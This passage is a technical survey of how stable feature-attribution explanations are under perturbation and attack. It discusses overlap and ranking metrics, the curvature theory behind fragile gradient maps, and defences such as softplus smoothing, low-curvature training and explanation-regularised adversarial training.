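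The window alone separates noise from an attack, because noise mostly moves highlights by a few pixels and an attack moves them much further. This supports Kamath and colleagues on random noise, but not the broader claim that fragility comes from the measure, since 72% of the top pixels after a top-k attack lie outside the window of every original top pixel. With the spread-out pixels, the score after that attack rises to 0.73, almost the same as the score after noise.

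Spreading the pixels out also changes the explanation being tested. Because chosen pixels must be at least four apart, a tumour of 20 × 20 pixels has room for only 25 of them. The other 975 of the 1,000 pixels have to come from the rest of the scan, however low their scores are. The map could stop highlighting the tumour entirely and the combined score would hardly change.

The smoothed rank correlations avoid part of this problem, because unrelated maps still score about 0 on average after smoothing. But real maps share some structure, such as a bright middle and dark corners. A tester can measure how much this affects any of the scores by comparing the maps of different images.

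The scores after an attack may also be too favourable, because the attacks in the table targeted other measures, while a determined attacker would target the window-based score itself. Kamath and colleagues tried this, but their modified attack did worse than the original, even on the new measure. They suggest that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas, and a better attack might still succeed.

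#### The survey

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to judge the maps. Each question showed a flower and two integrated gradients maps, without revealing which map came from a perturbed image. For one attacked image, plain overlap was 0.34 and the window-based score was 0.93. Of those who found at least one map convincing, 70% gave an answer that the researchers counted in favour of the window-based measure. The figure was 81% for a second attacked image and 94% for an image with random noise.

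The paper does not give the number of respondents, but the exact percentages match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers, so the groups may have been small.

The way the answers were classified is a bigger problem. The researchers counted three answers as agreement with the window-based measure: that both maps explain the image well and are similar, that both explain it well but are dissimilar, and that only the perturbed map explains it well. People who gave the second or third answer had said the maps differed. On another attacked image, with a window-based score of 0.88, more than half of the people counted as agreeing with that measure preferred the perturbed map. The survey therefore shows that many people accept perturbed maps as explanations of a flower, where a highlight on any petal looks sensible. It is much weaker evidence that the maps look the same, which is what a robustness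 score is supposed to measure.

### When a small shift matters

The significance of a three-pixel shift depends on what the image shows. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 cm, so when it is shrunk to 224 pixels across, each pixel represents about 1.8 mm. A lesion 5 mm wide is then fewer than three pixels across. If the highlight moves three pixels from the lesion's centre, it lands about 5.4 mm away, in healthy tissue, but a three-pixel window would still count this as a perfect match. On the same X-ray at 2,000 pixels across, a three-pixel shift is only 0.6 mm, too small to matter to a doctor.

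A tester should therefore choose the window in millimetres, based on the size of the smallest finding that matters, and then convert it to pixels. Tolerances chosen for photographs can be far too large for scans. For example, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) tests whether heatmaps fall on the right object, and expands the correct region by 15 pixels to compare coarse and fine maps fairly. On the small X-ray, 15 pixels would be about 27 mm.

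The choice of window can change which network scores higher. Under random noise, integrated gradients for the ordinary ResNet50 had a higher plain overlap than those for an adversarially trained version (0.26 against 0.19), but a slightly lower score with the three-pixel window (0.71 against 0.73).

Tables of personal data have no equivalent of a small shift. If the top reason for refusing a loan moves from income to the next column, the applicant is given a different reason, however close the two columns are in the file.

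### A small distance with different top features

Suppose a lender's explanation scores income at 0.40, savings at 0.35 and age at 0.25. One perturbation changes these scores to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25, and a different one changes them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The first new explanation is only 0.04 from the original in L2 distance, but savings have replaced income as the main reason. The second is almost six times as far away, at 0.24, but ranks the three features in the same order as the original.

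*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in maps from real models. In its tabular example, the perturbed explanation closer to the original kept two of the original's top three features, while the more distant one kept all three. In its image example, the closer map kept 36% of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one kept 92%.

The choice of attack matters as well as the choice of score. Chen and colleagues measured top-k overlap after two attacks on the same networks. One maximized the squared distance between the explanations before and after the attack, and the other reduced the gaps between the top features' scores and the rest. For an ordinarily trained network on ADHD, a dataset of graphs, 81% of the top 50 features stayed in the top 50 after the distance attack, but only 46% did after the ranking attack. On the COMPAS records,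 the figures for the top eight features were 99.7% and 84%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the two attacks were about equally effective, at 68% and 67%. A tester who reports top-k overlap after a distance attack can therefore make a network look nearly twice as stable as it is, and can't know in advance whether this will happen.

Distances can hide instability even when the input stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times. SHAP needs values for the features it treats as unknown, and each run took them from a new draw of 100 records. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. A bank that reran the software could therefore give a rejected applicant a different main reason for the decision.

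To judge whether such differences were large, Hwang and colleagues generated random attributions and rankings as reference points. Practically none of the differences between runs exceeded the reference by L2 distance, but 49% did for the same network when the top three features were compared. The two results differ partly because the random attributions split a fixed total score of 0.4 among the features, rather than matching the size of each applicant's actual scores. The changes in the leading feature don't depend on any reference, but they were much rarer on two smaller datasets, where the usual leading feature came first in about 96 to 97% of runs.

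Some measures give more weight to the top of the ranking. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses average overlap, the mean of the top-1 overlap, the top-2 overlap and so on, down to a chosen depth. In the earlier six-feature example, swapping only A and B gives an average overlap of 0.67 at depth 3, while swapping only E and F gives 1, although Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau gave both swaps the same score. Average overlap suits an explanation that lists a few reasons in order.

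### How far down a ranking can be trusted

With a method that samples at random, such as SHAP, a tester needs to know which positions in the ranking are settled before choosing $k$. The k-stability test of Conti and colleagues looks for the largest $k$ at which the top $k$ features stay clearly apart over repeated runs. If the scores vary normally with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance between two features whose average scores differ by $\Delta$ is

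$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Conti and colleagues require a distance of at least 0.9. Under these assumptions, the gap must be at least 2.7 standard deviations, which leaves about a 3% chance that a new run reverses the two features. They regard no threshold as right for every purpose and suggest stricter ones for uses such as medical diagnosis.

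If the standard deviation in the six-feature example is again 0.01, features need a gap of about 0.027. Before the perturbation, the scores were 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The first five are far enough apart, so $k$ is 5. After the perturbation, the order is B (0.35), A (0.20), D (0.18), C (0.17), F (0.06) and E (0.04). A and D are now too close, so $k$ falls to 2.

This result can still mislead, because the definition compares the top $k$ features only with one another and leaves out the feature just below them. After the perturbation, A counts as part of a stable top 2, but D could overtake it in about 8% of new runs. Interpreting top-k overlap requires knowing whether every feature inside the group is clearly separate from every feature outside it. Conti and colleagues describe a group version of their test that checks this.

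In the example, B is clearly separate from the rest, and so is the group of A, B, C and D, but the top-2 and top-3 groups are not. The tester can therefore rely on the top-1 overlap, which is 0, and the top-4 overlap, which is 1. The top-3 overlap of 0.67 may only reflect noise. Conti and colleagues found the same pattern in LIME explanations for a dataset of customers who might leave a company. The top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of customers, but the top four did so for only about 30%.

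*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) offers a bound that works without assuming normal distributions. If features $i$ and $j$ have average scores $\mu_i > \mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, the probability that a run puts them in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}$$

Adding this up over all pairs with one feature inside the top group and one outside it gives an upper bound on the probability that the group changes. In the example after the perturbation, the sum for the top 4 is about 0.075, so at least 92% of runs will select the same four features. For the top 3, the pair C and D alone gives a value of 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the scores of different features vary independently. This is doubtful for SHAP, whose scores must add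 up to a fixed total, so one can rise only if others fall.

Conti and colleagues' results for LIME and SHAP changed little when they used fewer than 50 runs per input, except on a dataset about mobile phones, where five runs made the features look further apart than they were. A large test can still take a long time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit records once, and five times as long for five runs.

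The method has three limits that matter for an audit:

- Conti and colleagues tested it only on tables, so its behaviour on heatmaps with thousands of nearly equal scores is unknown. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that $k$ falls as more features share the same range of scores.
- It does not perturb the input. Simple gradients return the same scores in every run, so they would get the best possible result even if a tiny perturbation could rearrange them.
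- Like other stability measures, it does not check whether the scores are correct.

The test can therefore help to choose $k$ but cannot replace a robustness test.

### What a test report should state

A figure such as "top-k overlap 0.7" can describe a stable explanation or one that is barely better than chance. To interpret it, a reader needs the following details:

- The value of $k$, the total number of features, and the reason for choosing $k$. For a lender this could be the number of reasons given to applicants.
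- The score for unrelated explanations. For heatmaps, the tester can compare maps of different images, such as scans of different patients, using exactly the same measure.
- The size of any window, in pixels and in millimetres where the image has a physical scale. The plain overlap and both versions of the window-based score should appear beside it.
- The quantity that the attack tried to change. If it differs from the reported measure, the result may be too favourable.
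- The agreement between repeated runs on the unchanged input, with the number of runs. If two runs on the same loan application share only 70% of their top features, an overlap of 70% after a perturbation gives no sign that the perturbation had any effect.

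## Why a prediction can hold while its explanation changes

A classifier's label depends on its score at the input, while a gradient explanation depends on the slope of that score. Two people standing a metre apart on opposite sides of a mountain ridge can be at the same height while the ground beneath them slopes in opposite directions. A network's score can have similar ridges, and a small perturbation that moves the input across one can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

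### A model with one ridge

The lender's model, which scores applicants by the larger of two features, has one ridge, where the features are equal. Suppose a screening model applies the same rule to two blood markers, A and B. Its score is $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the result is positive when $S$ exceeds 0.5. If a patient's levels are (1.01, 1.00) in one test and (1.00, 1.01) in the next, the score is 1.01 and the result is positive both times. But as with the lender, the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero flip from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01).

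The result stays positive as long as every marker changes by less than 0.51, because $S$ never changes by more than the largest change in any marker. The explanation can flip once the markers change by more than 0.005, because lowering A and raising B by 0.005 makes them equal. The prediction therefore tolerates changes about 100 times as large as the explanation does, and keeping the score steady does not remove the ridge where the explanation flips.

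A score can also have many small ripples instead of one ridge. Take $S = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100x_1)$, which never differs from $x_1 + x_2$ by more than 0.01. Its slope for marker A is $1 + \cos(100x_1)$, which can drop from 2 to 0 when A changes by only about 0.03. Integrated gradients average the slope along the line from the baseline, so the ripples mostly cancel and A's attribution stays within 0.01 of $x_1$. Averaging does not help with the ridge, because A is larger than B all along the line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00). This may partly explain why integrated gradients resisted the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues better than simple gradients did, but still changed considerably.

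### How fast the gradient turns

The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its Hessian is zero and no perturbation can change its gradient explanation. An explanation attack can work only if the model has some curvature, meaning that its gradient changes with the input.

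The same derivatives show why the score can barely change. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by approximately $\nabla S \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, and the first term is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of 20 per unit of distance in such a direction. A step of 0.1 then changes the gradient by 2 but the score by only 0.1. Halving the step halves the change in the gradient and quarters the change in the score.

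#### Why more features make it worse

Ghorbani and colleagues use a model with a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a smooth curve. A perturbation changes the importance of every feature by the proportion

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

An attacker who may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$ gets the largest effect by moving every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The product $w \cdot \delta$ is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the $d$ weights have equal magnitude and an L2 norm of 1, this sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If the changes have random signs instead, most of the contributions cancel, and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically only about $\epsilon$.

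The argument assumes that the model spreads its weights over many features. A model that uses only ten of its 150,528 inputs is no more fragile than one with only those ten. ImageNet photographs were easier to attack than CIFAR-10 images, which fits the theory, but the two experiments also used different networks.

The single-unit model leaves out the most important part of the problem. Its importance scores all change by the same proportion, so a rescaled heatmap would look the same, and the features would normally keep their order. The perturbation that changes the scores most also changes the prediction most.

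A second layer removes both limitations. In the network $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, each hidden unit responds to its own pattern $w_j$, and the gradient is a weighted sum of these patterns. If the patterns are at right angles, the most effective attack on the explanation moves the input along a single pattern and changes that pattern's weight in the sum. The score changes fastest along the gradient itself. With 100 hidden units that contribute equally, these two directions are about 84 degrees apart.

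Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe the two directions as orthogonal (at right angles). They first replaced the network's ReLU units with softplus and retrained it, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists. Unrelated directions would be expected to give the same result, since two directions chosen at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within about 2 degrees of a right angle. This is enough for an attacker, because a perturbation aimed at the explanation need not affect the prediction much.

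### Steering an explanation to a chosen picture

An attacker can use this freedom to choose the new explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, picked a target map $h^t$ and searched for an image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation and $g$ is the network's output for all classes. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. The search starts from the original image and takes 500 to 4,000 small steps, depending on the method and network. Softplus replaces ReLU only during the search, as in the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues.

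In one example, a photograph of a dog gets the explanation map of a cat. In another, the map contains a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. The main experiment tested six explanation methods on the network VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. Every image kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001, so a hospital that compared the full list of class probabilities before and after the manipulation would notice almost no difference. The manipulation also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

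The formula sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. The researchers instead checked afterwards that the images still looked alike, so their results are hard to compare with those from attacks under a fixed limit of 8 out of 255.

### The curvature theorem

All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so the explanation can change while the score stays the same only if the surface bends. In the two-marker model, the contour for a score of 1.01 is L-shaped, with a corner at (1.01, 1.01). The two test results lie on different arms of the L, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

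Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound for networks that use softplus with the smoothing setting $\beta$. They rescale the gradient to unit length, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

The number $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest bend of the surface near these inputs. The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof has four steps:

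1. The second derivatives of softplus are proportional to $\beta$ at their largest, so the Hessian cannot exceed $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights.
2. Dividing the Hessian by the length of the gradient gives the bending of the surface.
3. The theorem assumes that this length stays above some minimum, which puts a ceiling on the bending.
4. Adding up the greatest possible turn along the path gives the bound.

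The distance between two inputs along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. In the two-marker model, it is 0.02, while the straight-line distance is 0.014. On a heavily folded surface, two almost identical images could be far apart along the surface, and the theorem would then allow their explanations to differ greatly.

The theorem gives an upper bound on how much an explanation can change, so a large value does not prove that a network's explanations are unstable. For ReLU, which is the limit of softplus as $\beta$ grows, the bound is infinite. The attacks provide the evidence that real explanations change as much as they do. The theorem is useful in practice because it suggests lowering $\beta$ as a remedy.

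### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Like the lender's score, the two-marker score contains a ReLU unit, and replacing it with softplus rounds off the corner of the contour:

| Unit | Score at (1.01, 1.00) | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) | Gradient at (1.30, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.01 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | (1.00, 0.00) |
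| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.07 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.70 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.57, 0.43) |

With $\beta = 10$, the gradient barely changes between the two test results, but it is still clearly larger for marker A for the patient at (1.30, 1.00). The contour's maximum curvature is 7.1 and the two results are 0.014 apart, so by the theorem the rescaled gradient can change by at most 0.10. The actual change is also 0.10, compared with 1.41 for ReLU.

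However, the top-ranked marker still switches from A to B, so a report that names only that marker would be as unstable as before. A doctor who saw both scores, which smoothing has made almost equal, would know that the markers count about equally.

Too much smoothing hides real differences. With $\beta = 1$, marker B gets 43% of the credit for the patient at (1.30, 1.00), although a small change in B would not affect the original model's score. Smoothing can also change the diagnosis. A patient at (0.20, 0.20) tests negative with the original model but positive with the smoothed function, which gives a score of 0.89.

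Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing only the explanation. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions, and a copy with softplus units produces the explanation maps. Lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$ recovered the original explanation from manipulated images, and values around 1 worked well in their image networks. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly.

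SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection. For a one-layer network, the researchers proved that averaging the ReLU gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look alike. Softplus needs a single pass through the network and back, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 in total.

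In both cases the map explains a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference between the two functions' gradients the explanation gap. They estimate it from how much a method changes the graininess of the map. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the gradient maps of a ReLU network had a graininess of 0.390. SmoothGrad reduced this to 0.286, giving a gap of 0.104. A network trained with softplus units had a graininess of 0.202 and no gap, because its maps were its own gradients. Graininess describes the pattern within one map, so these figures do not show how much the maps would change under a perturbation, but they do support smoothing the model itself over smoothing only its explanations.

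### Networks with low curvature

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to perturbations that change the score. If the Hessian's overall size never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient can change by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path between the two inputs. Their bound on the Hessian depends on the size of the weights and the sharpness of the units. They therefore combined softplus units, weight decay to keep the weights small during training, and a direct penalty on the Hessian.

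Calculating the full Hessian would take one backward pass for every pixel, so the researchers estimated its size from random directions. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The correlation between the original and noisy maps rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for simple gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Very strong smoothing or weight decay reduced accuracy. The experiment used random noise rather than a search for damaging perturbations, so the maps may be much less stable in the worst case.

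Integrated gradients benefit because they are averages of gradients. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound for a single unit $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is now the unit's activation function and $u$ is the baseline:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{IG}} \le \Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - u\|\Big)\,\|x' - x\|$$

The first term remains even for a linear model because each score includes the feature's distance from the baseline, which the perturbation changes. The factor of one half appears because points near the baseline hardly move when the input changes.

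#### Separating curvature from scale

The size of the Hessian is an awkward measure of curvature. Multiplying a model's score by ten makes the Hessian ten times as large without changing which features matter. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide it by the size of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{C}_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

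The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For small perturbations, the relative change in the gradient is at most about $\mathcal{C}_f(x)$ times the L2 size of the perturbation. The networks use a version of softplus with an adjustable $\beta$, which training pushes down, and limit how much each layer can amplify its input.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average curvature fell from 271 to 70, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient lowered curvature to 25, again with almost no loss of accuracy. For a perturbation of size 0.01, the approximate bound on the change in the gradient falls from 271% to 25%. The earlier combination of softplus and weight decay also reached a curvature of 70, so much of the further drop seems to come from the gradient penalty.

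Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradients of their low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable under random noise, but the noise was very small, with an L2 size of at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that size changes each number in the image by about half a step out of 255 on average. Changing every number by 8 steps gives an L2 size of 1.74, and a curvature of 25 provides no useful guarantee at that distance. The researchers also measured the gradient of the training loss rather than the class score. Their method does not cover transformers' self-attention layers, so it does not apply directly to language models or to many current image models.

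### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the gradient for unstable explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues provide some support with a theorem that links grainy gradient maps to sharp changes in the network's score. However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether the noise in such maps reflects what the model has learned or the limitations of the attribution method.

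Other researchers want tests that assess the explanation method separately from the model. Kiourti and colleagues, for example, compare explanations only for inputs with similar scores. The two blood tests meet this condition because their scores are identical. However, a model can work differently at two inputs with equal scores. The flip would therefore count against the gradient method, even though the method calculated both slopes exactly.

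Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to separate the two causes within the attribution itself. Their method, ERIG, follows the same line from a baseline as integrated gradients. At each step it divides the change in the score among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$. A perturbation can change the attribution through the score's changes along the line, which the researchers think a faithful method should reflect, or through the weights. Raising $\tau$ makes the weights more equal and lowers the bound on the second effect. Across eleven image networks, Myana and colleagues report that stability was on average about 47 times that of the next-best method.

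This stability has a drawback in the two-marker model. With $\tau = 3$, the value the ERIG paper recommends for several image networks, ERIG gives (0.59, 0.42) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.42, 0.59) at (1.00, 1.01), a much smaller change than with integrated gradients. But a patient at (1.01, 0.20) also gets (0.59, 0.42), so marker B receives a credit of 0.42 even though removing it would leave the score at 1.01. The right $\tau$ depends on the size of the gradients, so a smaller value would suit this model better, but it would also bring back the large flip. The paper's faithfulness tests, in which ERIG did about as well as the best alternatives, use only the order of the features, so they would not detect credit spread too evenly.

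#### Correct scores and a wrong inference

For the patient at (1.01, 1.00), the gradient of (1, 0) is correct, because a tiny rise in marker A raises the score and a tiny rise in B does not. Integrated gradients are also correct by their own definition, because A is larger than B all the way from the baseline. But either explanation might lead a doctor to conclude, wrongly, that the positive result depends on A and that treating whatever raised A would make the result negative. B alone would still give a score of 1.00.

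The model does not need repair. A doctor may well want a warning when either marker is high, and any model that follows this rule exactly will have a ridge where the markers are equal. Smoothing the ridge as far as possible would replace the maximum with the average. A patient at (0.90, 0) would then score 0.45 and test negative, despite one very high marker.

The mistake is to treat a list of local scores as the reason for the decision. "Either marker is high enough on its own" is a better explanation, and it holds for both test results. An auditor can find it by setting each marker to zero in turn and then both together. The result stays positive after each single change and becomes negative only when both are zero. This is easy with two features, but images have too many features to test every combination.

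Sometimes it is clear whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. If LIME lists different features each time it runs on an unchanged input, the variation cannot come from the model. If two indistinguishable scans get very different scores, the model needs to be examined, whatever the heatmaps look like. When the scores agree but the gradients differ, as in the two-marker model, the auditor has to find out what the model computes before deciding which is at fault.

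### Whether uncertainty gives a warning

If unstable explanations occur mainly where a model has seen too little data, a hospital could use the model's uncertainty to decide which explanations to withhold. Mikriukov and colleagues found that explanations were less stable at high uncertainty, and they also tested this idea. They added noise to records from three datasets and used SHAP to explain a random forest's predictions. They counted an explanation as stable if its Kendall correlation with the original explanation was at least 0.7.

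| Dataset | Stable explanations among all cases | Stable explanations after removing the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |
| Wine | 65% | 73.5% |

The percentages for all cases follow from the paper's precision and recall figures. The filter worked very well for beans and rice but left more than a quarter of the wine explanations unstable. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the wine data's subjective quality ratings, which make the model's uncertainty too similar across cases to separate them well. For a neural network explained with LIME, removing the most uncertain half of the wine cases lowered average stability from 0.75 to 0.73.

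The test probably overstates how well the filter works. The researchers measured uncertainty on the noisy copies and mixed ten noise levels, so the filter could succeed partly by removing the noisiest copies. Their comparison at fixed noise levels, which used the uncertainty of the original records, is better evidence that some cases are more fragile from the start.

The evidence for images is much weaker. As noise increased over seven levels, average uncertainty rose and the average similarity of the maps fell, which gave a perfect rank correlation of −1. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with noise would also have a perfect rank correlation, so this result does not show that uncertainty can identify the individual images with unstable maps.

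Uncertainty is also unlikely to reveal a deliberate attack on an explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations, but these were designed to change the prediction rather than the explanation. The model with two blood markers could have been trained on thousands of patients near (1.01, 1.00) and correctly report low uncertainty about the positive result, and its gradient would still flip. A hospital can reasonably treat high uncertainty as a quick reason to distrust an explanation, but low uncertainty does not make the explanation safe to rely on.

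## Training for stable explanations and proving limits on change

Developers worried about perturbations usually start with adversarial training, which is meant to protect the predicted label. If it also made explanations stable, developers would not need a separate defence for them.

### Whether robust predictions bring robust explanations

Theory gives some reason to expect this. According to Kamath and colleagues, Chalasani and colleagues showed in 2020 that adversarial training under an L-infinity limit makes integrated gradients stable in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

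A model with a single unit shows the connection. Suppose the model's loss $\ell$, the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce, depends only on $w \cdot x$. To raise the loss as far as possible, an attacker moves every feature to the limit in the direction that hurts. Integrated gradients can divide the increase among the features if they start from the original input $x$ instead of a black picture and end at the perturbed input $\tilde{x}$. Every feature pushes the loss upwards, so no contributions cancel, and

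$$\ell(\tilde{x}) = \ell(x) + \|\mathrm{IG}(x, \tilde{x})\|_1$$

Training that lowers the loss at $\tilde{x}$ therefore also limits the total attribution of the change.

In deeper networks, the contributions of different inputs to a change in the loss can cancel. For example, the model with two blood markers scores a patient by the higher one. Moving a patient from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) first lowers the score by 0.005 through marker A and then raises it by 0.005 through marker B. The loss is the same at both points, so adversarial training does not penalize the move, although the gradient explanation has switched from marker A to marker B.

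The experimental results are also mixed. Kamath and colleagues attacked integrated gradients on four small datasets, with images of handwritten digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. On all four, adversarially trained networks kept more of their top pixels than ordinary ones. In Wang and Kong's 2022 paper, adversarial training raised the top-k overlap under attack from 47% to 72% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 43% to 32% on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing dataset. For Fashion-MNIST, Wang and Kong let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the limit Kamath and colleagues used, which may explain why the papers disagree.

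On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. They added random noise and measured the overlap among the top 1,000 pixels:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 |
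| LRP | 0.10 | 0.24 |

GradSHAP is a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

Four of the six methods became less stable. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets, but the table is weak evidence for such a broad claim because it covers only one network of each kind and uses random noise, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for the worst case. A test with explanation attacks might have given a different result. The table does show that developers can't rely on adversarial training to make explanations stable as well, and need to measure that stability with the attribution method their product will use.

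### Penalising changes in the explanation

A more direct approach adds a term for the explanation to the training loss. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues proposed the first such defence in 2019. In the notation of Wang and Kong, who used it for comparison, training minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x}} \|\mathrm{IG}(x, \tilde{x})\|_1$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is the largest total attribution that any permitted perturbation can produce, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Finding the maximum takes a search for every training image.

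This penalty measures change along the path from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ rather than the difference between the two maps. If the score replaces the loss, the same move between the two blood test results adds only 0.01 to the penalty, even though it completely flips integrated gradients computed from a baseline of zero.

Wang and Kong's own method, the integrated gradients regulariser (IGR), compares the maps themselves and penalises the angle between them:

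$$L(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

Here $L(\tilde{x}, y)$ is the loss of some form of adversarial training for an image with the correct label $y$. This loss protects the prediction, which the angle alone would not do.

Ideally, training would search for the $\tilde{x}$ that turns the map furthest. To save time, Wang and Kong reuse the perturbed images that adversarial training has already produced, so the network may never be trained on the perturbations that damage its explanations most. They say their method needs a similar amount of computation to earlier methods. That amount is still considerable, because each map requires many gradient calculations on top of the search for perturbed images.

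The next table gives top-k overlap and Kendall's tau for integrated gradients under attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32%, 0.10 | 43%, 0.19 | 47%, 0.17 |
| Standard adversarial training | 34%, 0.18 | 32%, 0.15 | 72%, 0.56 |
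| Jiefeng Chen's penalty | 36%, 0.16 | 52%, 0.34 | 74%, 0.58 |
| TRADES | 36%, 0.21 | 57%, 0.26 | 78%, 0.69 |
| TRADES with IGR | 56%, 0.45 | 81%, 0.66 | 80%, 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the improvement comes from TRADES. The angle penalty adds only two points of overlap there, compared with 20 or more on the other two datasets. The benefit also depends on the form of adversarial training. When Wang and Kong added IGR to standard adversarial training on MNIST, the overlap fell from 34.4% to 33.4%.

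They trace the benefit to the network's ReLU units. The gradient of a ReLU network depends on which units are active, so two images that activate the same units get the same gradient. For a single layer with random weights, Wang and Kong show that the cosine similarity of the two maps is approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{active for both images})}{\sqrt{P(\text{active for } x)\,P(\text{active for } \tilde{x})}}$$

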